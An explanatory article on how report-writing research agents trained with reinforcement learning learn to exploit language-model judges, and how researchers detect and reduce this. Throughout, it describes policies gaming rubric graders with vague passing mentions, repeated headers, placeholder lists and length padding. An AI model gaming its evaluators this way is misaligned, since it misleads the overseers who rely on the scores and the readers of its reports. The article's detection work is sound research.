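# How Report-Writing Research Agents Exploit Model Judges, and What Has Reduced It

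## How is a research agent trained on a model judge's score?

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for sources over several steps, then writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer commercial versions, usually called "deep research", and academic groups have released open ones, such as the model in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026). Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like that in the high-scoring attempts. No simple test can score a report, so a second language model, called the judge, usually does it.

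A judge's score only approximates the quality of a report, so the model being trained can learn to raise the score without writing better reports. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation.

### From question to report

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research agents, divides their work into four parts: breaking the question into smaller queries, acquiring information, managing the memory of earlier findings, and writing the answer. In many agents, a single model does all of this in a loop. The agent in *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has only two tools. One runs a web search and returns addresses with short snippets, and the other opens a chosen page and extracts its text. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is given,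 so earlier findings stay available on later turns. On the final turn, the model reasons once more and writes the report.

An agent asked whether congestion charges reduce air pollution in cities might search for evaluations, open a study, find that it measures traffic rather than air pollution, search again in narrower terms, read three more pages and write two thousand words. The model being trained, which the technical literature calls the policy, chooses each of these steps rather than following a script.

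### Why a report has no answer key

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two end products: a concise answer to an objective question, and a structured, cited report on an open one. A program can compare the concise answer with a stored solution, but the comparison is crude. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that requiring an exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The usual softer measure, a word-overlap score called F1, can be high for a wrong answer. If the stored answer is "signed in 1992" and the agent writes "signed in 1929", two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67.

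A judge that is given the stored answer does much better. Wan and colleagues ran their experiments only on short questions. Their cheap training judge agreed 97.62% of the time with the more expensive model that graded the tests, and training on the cheap judge's verdicts produced a clearly better agent than training on F1.

A report has no stored answer that a judge can check it against. Two good reports on congestion charges can cite different studies, organise them differently and share hardly a sentence. Reports are also long. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected reports from 19 families of systems and found that most ran to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a few above 10,000. Training requires grades for so many reports that relying on human experts alone would cost too much. So a model judge has to grade the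 text using some description of what a good report contains. OpenAI trained its own product partly this way. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the tasks ranged from ones with known answers to open-ended ones with grading rubrics, and a reasoning model did the grading.

Without a rubric, model judges are far from reliable at ranking several reports on the same question, which is close to what the training algorithm needs from them. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on sets of two, three or four reports of similar length. Other model judges set the reference order using each benchmark's own rubric, and annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them removed the cases where they completely disagreed. GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time. With four reports, it got the whole order right in 33% of cases and the best model did so in 61%, though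 there were only 33 such sets.

### Three ways to turn a report into a number

The simplest reward is one overall grade. The judge reads the question and the report and returns a number, commonly from 1 to 10. A prompt in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has this form. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) also describes a reward for the overall quality of a finished report, as part of training a report writer end to end. An overall grade is easy to produce but doesn't show the reasons for it, so if the judge gives higher grades for headings or length, that preference affects the reward unnoticed.

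A rubric makes the grounds explicit. It is a list of criteria, usually specific to the question, each with a weight. The judge decides for each criterion whether the report meets it, and the score is the share of the total weight that the report earns:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here each w is a weight, and each s is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if it does not. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Shao and colleagues let the judge award half marks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also includes criteria that describe faults. These criteria carry negative weights, and the answer earns credit when the judge finds the fault absent.

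Language models usually write the rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. For research agents, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) first builds a tree of evidence, then derives both the question and the rubric from it.

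In an intermediate method, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single grade. Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train a small model to answer medical questions without searching. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained on overall grades given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training reward and the test grades, so some of the gain could be skill at satisfying GPT-4o-mini. On multiple-choice science questions, where the right answer is known, the gain was up to 7%.

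The training judge, the one whose score is the reward, is often a weak one because rubrics cost money to apply. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) estimates that grading one report with a large model would take dozens of calls, and describes training a dedicated rubric judge on a strong model's verdicts instead. Yang and colleagues put the cost of their stronger judge at twenty times that of their training judge, so they could afford to use it only for periodic checks.

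A citation check covers only whether the sources in a report support the claims they accompany. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) splits this into whether the source is relevant to the claim, whether it factually supports the claim, and whether the link opens. A program can test the link, but the other two questions need a judge. A report can pass all three checks and still be poor if none of its claims bear on the question it was meant to answer. Shao and colleagues therefore use a citation reward alongside their rubric score.

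### From scores to training

Whatever produces the score, something has to turn it into a change in the model. Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, and the judge scores them all. GRPO then computes an advantage for each:

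advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer scored above its group's average, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if it scored below, which gives it a negative one. The larger the advantage, positive or negative, the more the update changes those probabilities, within a limit on how much one step can change the model.

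Suppose the rubric for the congestion-charge question has four criteria. The report should state how much pollution changed (weight 4), explain whether traffic moved to other roads (weight 3), compare at least two cities (weight 2) and open with a summary (weight 1). The policy writes four reports.

| Report | What the judge credits | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pollution change | 0.4 | −1.07 |
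| B | pollution change, summary | 0.5 | −0.53 |
| C | pollution change, two cities | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | pollution change, other roads, two cities | 0.9 | +1.60 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.187, so D's advantage is 0.3 divided by 0.187, or 1.60. (Some implementations, including that of Zhu and colleagues, use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. D would then get +1.39. The signs and the order stay the same.)

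Now suppose that D never explains where the traffic went. It has one sentence saying that surrounding roads may see some changes, and the judge accepted that as an explanation. D should have scored 0.6, the same as C. Scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 would have given advantages of −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90. The judge's mistake nearly doubles the push towards D and removes the push towards C, which met the same criteria.

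GRPO gives every token the policy wrote in one attempt the same advantage, as Zhu and colleagues explain, so training on D makes its searches, its sound paragraphs and its vague sentence all more likely. A single update doesn't favor the vague sentence over the rest of D. But if such sentences keep earning credit over thousands of questions, while the rest of the winning reports varies, the habit of writing them accumulates. Yang and colleagues argue that this is worst for stock criteria such as "well-organized", which recur in many rubrics, because an easy way to satisfy one of them earns credit on every question that includes it.

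The formula also determines which of the judge's errors affect training. If a judge scores every report in the group too high by the same amount, the excess disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. Only errors that favour some reports over others affect the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a group with small gaps between its scores count as much as one with large gaps. If the four scores had been 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.63, the advantages would have been exactly those in the table. So when the reports in a group are nearly equal in quality, a slight preference by the judge can decide which of them training reinforces.

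### Where score and quality come apart

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as a sum:

judge score = true quality + judge bias + noise

The bias term covers anything that systematically changes the score without improving the text, such as a preference for long answers or flattery. Noise is random error. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls.

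That condition is strict because, as Mahmoud and colleagues observe, a policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, and both raise the score. A broader and more useful definition of exploitation is raising the training score in ways that do not improve, or that harm, the quality the score is meant to measure, whatever else happens in the run. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers usually substitute a reference judge, a stronger or independent model that grades the policy's output but whose grades are never used as rewards.

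Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of the problem. The first is a judge that misapplies a criterion, as happened with report D. The training judge has over-credited a report when it marks a criterion as met and the reference judge marks it as unmet. The second source is a rubric that omits something important. The congestion-charge rubric has no criterion for whether the rest of the report is true, so a report could meet all four criteria, include twenty invented statistics, and still get 1.0 from a judge that made no mistakes. Rubrics are open to this when they consist mostly of presence criteria, which a report meets by including something rather than by being correct or leaving something out.

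The judge's misreading accounts for 0.3 of D's score. Any difference between the remaining 0.6 and the score the report deserves comes from the rubric. A better judge can correct the misreading, but it can't apply criteria that are missing from the rubric.

Researchers have looked for exploitation in five features of long answers and reports. An agent might write at greater length, because a longer text has more chances to include what a criterion asks for. It might use a confident or self-praising tone, which could sway a judge that cannot check the claims. It might pad its citations, or copy passages from its sources so that its claims are sure to match its citations. It might mention a criterion's topic without meeting the criterion, as in report D. And it might add unsupported claims, if the reward counts detail without verifying it. Much of the controlled evidence comes from models that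 write long answers without searching, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. A research agent can see sources and often has a citation reward, so a behaviour found in those models may be weaker, stronger or absent in an agent.

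## How can exploitation be told from real improvement?

Improvement and exploitation both raise the training judge's score, so researchers also track a reference judge's score. At regular points during training, they have both judges grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of questions. If both scores rise, the improvement is probably real, because training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting the reference judge's mistakes. If the training judge's score keeps rising after the reference judge's score has levelled off or started to fall, the policy has probably started to exploit the training judge.

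The pattern predates rubric rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) described it in reward models, networks trained to predict a quality score directly. Yang and colleagues recount that as optimisation against the reward model continued, the score from the better measure rose, peaked and then fell.

### Two curves that part

Yang and colleagues looked for the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions without searching. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded each answer against a rubric of about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 questions that had not appeared in training. These questions came from the hard part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

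GPT-4o-mini's score and the reference judge's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On the training questions, GPT-4o-mini's score averaged 98% from step 400 to step 600, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline.

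Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on science questions and with smaller models. This table gives the reference judge's score at its peak and its average over steps 400 to 600, in per cent:

| Policy | Medicine, peak | Medicine, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

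A peak is the highest of about thirty noisy measurements, so it is partly due to chance, and comparing it with an average somewhat overstates the decline. This matters for the medical runs, where scores fall 3 to 5 points and each row comes from a single training run, but it can't account for the falls of 16 to 22 points in the science runs. These runs had no countermeasure. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to test one called rubric dropout, which hides a random part of the rubric at each step.

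### What a constant bias cannot do

GPT-4o-mini is probably a generous judge, but generosity alone would not produce these curves. Suppose that the bias term in Wang and colleagues' sum is constant, so that the training judge always gives 25 points too many and the reference judge always gives 5 too few. If true quality rises from 40 to 50 and then falls to 45, the training judge's scores are 65, 75 and 70, and the reference judge's are 35, 45 and 40. The curves stay 30 points apart and turn at the same moment. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret only changes in the gap, not its size.

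The gap between the training score and the reference score can widen without any exploitation. If the training judge awards two points for every point of real improvement and the reference judge awards fewer, the gap grows as the policy gets better. Both scores still move in the same direction, because both depend only on quality. A reference score that falls while the training score rises is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a widening gap.

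The training and reference scores can diverge when either judge has a bias that depends on what the policy writes. If the bias is in the training judge, the policy has learned to produce something that judge overvalues, which is exploitation. But suppose the reference judge marks down long answers regardless of content, and the policy learns to write longer answers with more correct content. The training score would rise and the reference score would fall, even though the answers had improved. Quality can also fall without the scores diverging, because both scores rise if both judges overvalue the same thing.

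Yang and colleagues acknowledge that diverging curves don't rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also looked at individual criteria and the answers themselves. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the criteria and Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited 48.7%. Only 2.5% were credited by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not by GPT-4o-mini. This one-sided disagreement fits exploitation, but a reference judge that had grown harsher would also produce it. The answers are better evidence, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but contain little information.

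When problems have known answers, a program can serve as the reference instead of a model. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with a model judge as its only reward, while a hidden program compared each final answer with the stored one. A blind hand check of 200 responses agreed with the program on 195, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format. The researchers counted an output as an exploit if it matched a known empty pattern, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and the judge accepted it although the program marked it wrong. To exclude the judge's constant error rate, they counted only the rise in such outputs since step 0, and they required a rise of at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks.

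Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. In 33 of them, fine-tuning had planted the patterns in the policy beforehand, so the count doesn't show how often exploitation would arise naturally. The runs do show that exploitation can occur when there is no second model judge whose preferences could explain it. No such program exists for a research report.

### Counting false credits

Overall scores don't show how much of a gain is false, so Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to measure that share. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again without search, on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge. Only the judge and the questions differed between runs. As a reference, they used a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3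 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference between their verdicts comes from how the judges applied the criteria.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were wrong passes, which occurred on 10% of criteria in medicine and 20% in science.

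The measure they built is called the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps the policy answers 300 test questions per subject, and the calculation then goes as follows:

1. Find the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. These are the newly credited criteria.
2. Among them, find those that all three panel members reject.
3. Divide the total weight of the rejected ones by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

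At the previous checkpoint, the policy's congestion-charge report earned credit only for stating how much pollution changed. Now the training judge also credits it for explaining where traffic went (weight 3), comparing two cities (weight 2) and opening with a summary (weight 1). All three panel members reject the traffic explanation, while two reject the comparison and one accepts it. The exploitation rate is the rejected weight divided by the newly credited weight, which is 3/6, or 50%. The comparison doesn't count as exploitation because one panel member's acceptance is enough to clear a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

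The measure counts only new credits, so it reflects what training has just changed. If GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited the same criteria at every checkpoint, those errors would have raised the score it gave but wouldn't have counted toward the rate.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited weight given for things that no panel member could find in the answers rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Larger policies did no better on this measure. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave these larger models higher scores overall.

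The rate could rise a little without any new exploitation. The policy writes fresh answers at each checkpoint, so some credits come and go by chance, and these chance credits make up more of the total once learning slows. The comparison with the stronger judge partly addresses this concern, because under that judge the rate stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The calculation therefore does not produce a climb in every run. However, Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration.

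These runs produced both real improvement and exploitation. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then flattened and ended at 0.36. For the science policy, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and stayed close to that. By the panel's standard, most of the early gains in GPT-4o-mini's score were sound, but most of the later ones weren't.

As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' rubrics. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. They describe this as losing 25% of its gain, though their listed scores give about 19%. The decline is modest either way, and the policy still ended well above its starting model. Stopping at step 200 would have produced a better model with less than half the compute.

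### Which reference judge?

A panel's verdicts are useful only to the extent that they agree with people's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all their judges with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The answers in this test came from older GPT-4 models that had never been trained against any of these judges. The test therefore shows that the panel agrees with experts on ordinary answers about as well as experts agree with one another, but not whether its errors stay the same once a policy has been trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

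*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers some direct evidence on how much the choice of reference matters. It describes training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, again without search, using scores from a judge called Doubao-mini. Two other models then graded the results on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The trained model scored 8 points lower than the untrained one when graded by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and 28 points lower when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different family.

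The two judges also disagreed more after the policy was trained. For 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. For the trained models' answers, that share was between 44% and 46%. This is direct evidence of a bias that changes with the policy, most likely because the policy learned to produce what the Doubao family scores too highly. There is some reason to trust DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts in these disagreements, because its agreement with physicians on HealthBench's own test was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65.

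*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also has judges compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's in pairs, without a rubric. In science, two reference judges, neither of which had supplied the reward, contradicted each other. Leaving out ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers about 99% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's about 90% of the time. With only one of these judges, the researchers would have reported a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on which they chose. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers, so the conclusion that training made the answers worse is much safer there.

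The rubric matters as well as the judge, since two judges that apply the same rubric share its omissions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the panel, grading with the rubric, scored the trained medical policy higher than the untrained model. When overall quality was graded on a seven-point scale with no rubric, the trained policy scored 2.26 points lower than the untrained model in medicine and 1.65 points lower in science. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same answers against two sets of criteria. It gave the trained policy 5 points more than the untrained model on the benchmark's question-specific criteria, but 28 points less on the physicians' held-out criteria.

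So a reference that uses the training rubric is well suited to finding misread criteria, but checking whether the answers got better requires a reference with different criteria or none.

### A check that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models over every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that uses only the policy. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

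First, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers in two situations: with the rubric still in its instructions, and with the question alone. For each answer they take the average log-probability per token, so that long and short answers count equally. The gap is the difference:

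gap = (average log-probability without the rubric) − (average log-probability with the rubric)

The policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view, so they are normally more probable in that situation, and the gap is negative. If a typical token had a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, the gap would be about −0.69. A gap close to zero means that the policy, given only the question, already tends to write what it would write if told the criteria. (In mathematical terms, the gap with its sign reversed estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two ways of writing, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.)

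This can work as a measure of progress because the answers written with the rubric in view stay good, so they act as a fixed target. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. The ordinary answers get closer to the target when the policy really learns, and stop approaching it or move away when the policy drifts towards text that merely fools GPT-4o-mini.

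Across the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more convincing evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's score was highest at or near the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training score.

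Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether longer answers alone could explain the result. Answers grew more under the weak judge than under the strong one. In medicine, they reached 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge, compared with 2.8 times under the strong one. If length were closing the gap, the gap should have closed further under the weak judge, but it closed further under the strong one.

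The gap has narrower uses than a panel. It can help researchers decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show which criteria the judge got wrong. It also misses anything the rubric omits, because the target answers were written to satisfy that rubric. The evidence for it comes from models that answer directly, without searching. A research agent's report depends heavily on its search results, and seeing the rubric would change the searches too.

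### A mismatch in a real research agent

The evidence from an actual research agent is much less clear-cut. While developing DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues noticed that the models with the highest training scores did not necessarily do best on benchmarks. In their clearest example, they applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B and to a version first fine-tuned on about 16,000 example research sessions, most of which involved searching. The run without fine-tuning reached a higher training score but did far worse on the benchmarks and made many more tool calls.

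This comparison is between separate runs and does not show training and benchmark scores diverging within a single run. Shao and colleagues usually found that, when runs started from the same model, gains in training score came with gains on the benchmarks. DR Tulu is therefore not an example of the rise and fall that Yang and colleagues recorded.

Shao and colleagues offer exploitation as one explanation for the policy's poor benchmark scores. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training scores, whereas the benchmarks used GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, each with its own grading prompts. The policy may have learned to raise its scores from GPT-4.1-mini in ways that don't raise its scores from the other judges. But the benchmarks also used different rubrics, some written by experts, which may include criteria that were rare in the training rubrics. In that case, the policy could have learned to meet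 the training criteria without exploiting any judge and still have scored badly on the benchmarks.

Their remaining suggestion is that a weaker starting model may produce groups of answers that are all poor, leaving the judge to choose between them on superficial features. GRPO would make this worse, because it magnifies small differences within a group. This would still be a kind of exploitation, but caused as much by the starting model as by the judge. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the questions, rubrics, judges and grading prompts all differed between training and testing. Regrading the same reports with a second judge, using the training rubrics, would isolate the judge's effect.

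An agent's training score can also change for reasons unrelated to its judge. Shao and colleagues ran out of paid search credits several times during training. The search tool returned errors and the training score dropped, yet the model at step 1,900 did significantly better on benchmarks than the one at step 1,000, just before the first such failure. The score later jumped after they restarted the run. Researchers could attribute a sudden score change in a model without tools to the policy or the judge, but with an agent they first have to rule out the tools.

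Searching also adds noise. When Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice with the same search tools on 900 HealthBench questions, the scores for the same question differed by 17 points on average. Grading one fixed set of answers twice moved the overall average by less than 0.2 points, so nearly all the variation came from producing the answers. It is therefore especially important with agents that both judges grade the same saved reports, because two separate sets could differ by chance.

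Research reports are also harder for the reference judge to grade than answers written from memory. Liu and colleagues found that limited knowledge hindered model judges when they graded long reports and answers to questions that need recent information. A report may cite a study published after the reference judge's training ended. Without the agent's sources, that judge can't tell an accurate account of the study from an invented one, so its score may rise along with the training judge's.

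## Why do reports become longer, and are the added claims true?

Answers grew longer during training in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. They grew less under the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, than under GPT-4o-mini. Under the stronger judge, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters (roughly 350 to 950 words). Science answers grew to 1.6 times their original length under the stronger judge and 2.4 times under GPT-4o-mini. These models answered from memory, so the added length doesn't come from finding more sources.

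### What a rubric gives credit for

The most likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which require the answer to include something, carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that was for particular facts, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The rest was for lists, topics, safety advice and style. Absence-based criteria, which require the answer to be correct or to leave something out, carried only 8.6% of the weight.

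Before training, the policy's answers met 27.6% of the weight on presence criteria and 51.6% of the weight on absence-based ones. Given the shares above, the policy could still gain about 65% of the total weight by including more, but could lose only about 4% by including something false or unwanted. The imbalance is greater in the congestion-charge rubric, where all four criteria are presence criteria.

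Training moved the policy in the direction of these incentives. Satisfaction of presence criteria rose to 42.5%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety advice, which often takes one stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor. Criteria that require a particular fact rose less, from 21.1% to 33.7%, but they are weighted so heavily that they account for nearly half of the total gain. So a good part of the added text was content the rubric had asked for. Satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell slightly, to 49.6%, because of criteria that forbid something. Satisfaction of criteria about correctness rose a little, from 36.2% to 39.1%.

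Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between presence criteria and length is only a correlation. They compared each question's answers at eight checkpoints and found that answers meeting more presence criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.525. For absence-based criteria, the correlation was practically zero. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but length and presence credit both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither had caused the other.

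Both training judges used the same rubrics, yet answers grew much more under GPT-4o-mini, so the rubrics can't be the whole explanation either. A plausible reason is that a lenient judge accepts a passing mention as meeting a criterion, which gives each extra sentence a better chance of raising the score. With only one run per judge, chance could also explain part of the difference.

### Are the longer answers better?

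Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models in their reference panel compare the trained policy's medical answers with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it. The trained policy came from the run with the stronger training judge, so misread criteria explain little of the reversal.

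The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The preference for the untrained model came partly from the rating instructions. They told the judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to rate conciseness just before giving the overall grade. That standard is reasonable for a medical answer, but someone who commissions a research report may care more about completeness. The reversal shows that the rubric left out qualities these judges were told to reward, but not that every reader would prefer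 the shorter text.

The same policy's answers to HealthBench questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length, and their overall rating fell by only 0.24 and conciseness by 1.38. Where both methods produced a clear winner, the panel without a rubric chose the untrained model on only 57% of questions. Quality fell less where answers grew less, although HealthBench's questions also differ from the training questions in other ways. Its physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria, so rubrics don't have to be as unbalanced as the training ones.

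### Are the added claims true?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether longer answers were less accurate by extracting the factual claims from answers to 200 questions at eight checkpoints and counting the incorrect ones. Total claims and incorrect claims both increased during training. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria contained more claims (a correlation of 0.439) and more incorrect claims (0.204), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.008).

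The added claims were probably about as reliable as the ones the model already made. The answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. This conclusion rests on averages and correlations, which could hide some drift in accuracy. On HealthBench, the share of incorrect claims generally held steady or rose during training.

The panel's rating for factual correctness could have fallen even if the error rate stayed the same, because the rating is based on the number of wrong claims rather than their share. One or two wrong claims earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. An answer with 2 wrong claims out of 20 would get a 5. If it doubled to 40 claims with 4 wrong, it would get a 3, although 10% of the claims are wrong in both versions. Read literally, the measured fall of 0.85 means roughly one more wrong claim per answer, in a text nearly three times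 as long.

Whether the added true claims outweigh the added false ones depends on how the text is used. A patient may act on any single sentence, so one more false claim matters even if several true ones come with it. A research agent can check its claims against sources, so its error rate as it writes more could differ from that of a model answering from memory.

### When the extra text adds nothing

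The medical policy trained with the stronger judge became more complete, but in Yang and colleagues' runs without a countermeasure, answers grew longer without covering more. The late answers were very long and contained repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, every one reached the length limit. By step 600, the reference judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter science policy had fallen to about 46%. If the extra text had covered more of what the questions asked, that score should have held up, since the reference judge also graded against a rubric.

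By the end, at step 600, the reports did worst on the content that takes the most work to write. The reference judge passed 41.9% of the criteria that asked for a comparison and 59.5% of those that asked for an example. A list with headings can appear to meet both kinds of criteria without doing so.

A length limit may also have stopped answers from growing further in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini. Those answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, which implies an average of about 8,500 characters. That is roughly as much text as the 2,000 tokens Mahmoud and colleagues allowed per answer.

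Repetition is an even more obvious shortcut when the reward depends directly on length. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words without searching. Another model estimated a suitable word-count range for each request, and outputs within that range earned the full length reward. They also penalized repeated content, because a policy can easily reach the target by writing nearly identical paragraphs. Another part of the reward came from a model trained on human preferences about writing, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy. A policy could still fill the space with varied, fluent and false material without incurring the repetition penalty.

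### Do judges of research reports favour length?

None of these trained models was a research agent. Whether an agent would face the same pressure depends partly on how judges score longer research reports that add no useful content.

*RubricAtlas* (2026) directly tests whether padding raises scores, using 30 reports that three agents wrote for ten tasks. The researchers made each report 40% longer, either by adding irrelevant text from another field of research or by duplicating paragraphs, and had two judges grade it again. Compared with regrading the unchanged report, padding raised scores by between 0 and 1.1 points, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Deleting every passage that answered one of the questions a report was supposed to cover lowered the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other.

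This is good evidence against a strong preference for length itself, but training on such a judge could still make reports longer. Padding neither raised nor lowered the scores, so an agent would have no reason to leave out a paragraph that has even a small chance of meeting a criterion. The test was also too small to detect gains below about 3 points. Across the unedited reports, one judge gave longer reports higher scores, a trend that would predict a gain of 3.1 points for 40% more text. When the reports in a group are nearly equal in quality, GRPO can turn an effect of that size into a strong incentive to write more.

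*DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research agents, includes a larger but less controlled comparison. Across 800 reports, word count was almost uncorrelated with the judge's average quality score. The researchers also checked each of the 50 tasks separately, in case the judge preferred long reports on some tasks and short ones on others, and the two had cancelled out. They found little association on most tasks, though 16 reports per task give only a rough estimate.

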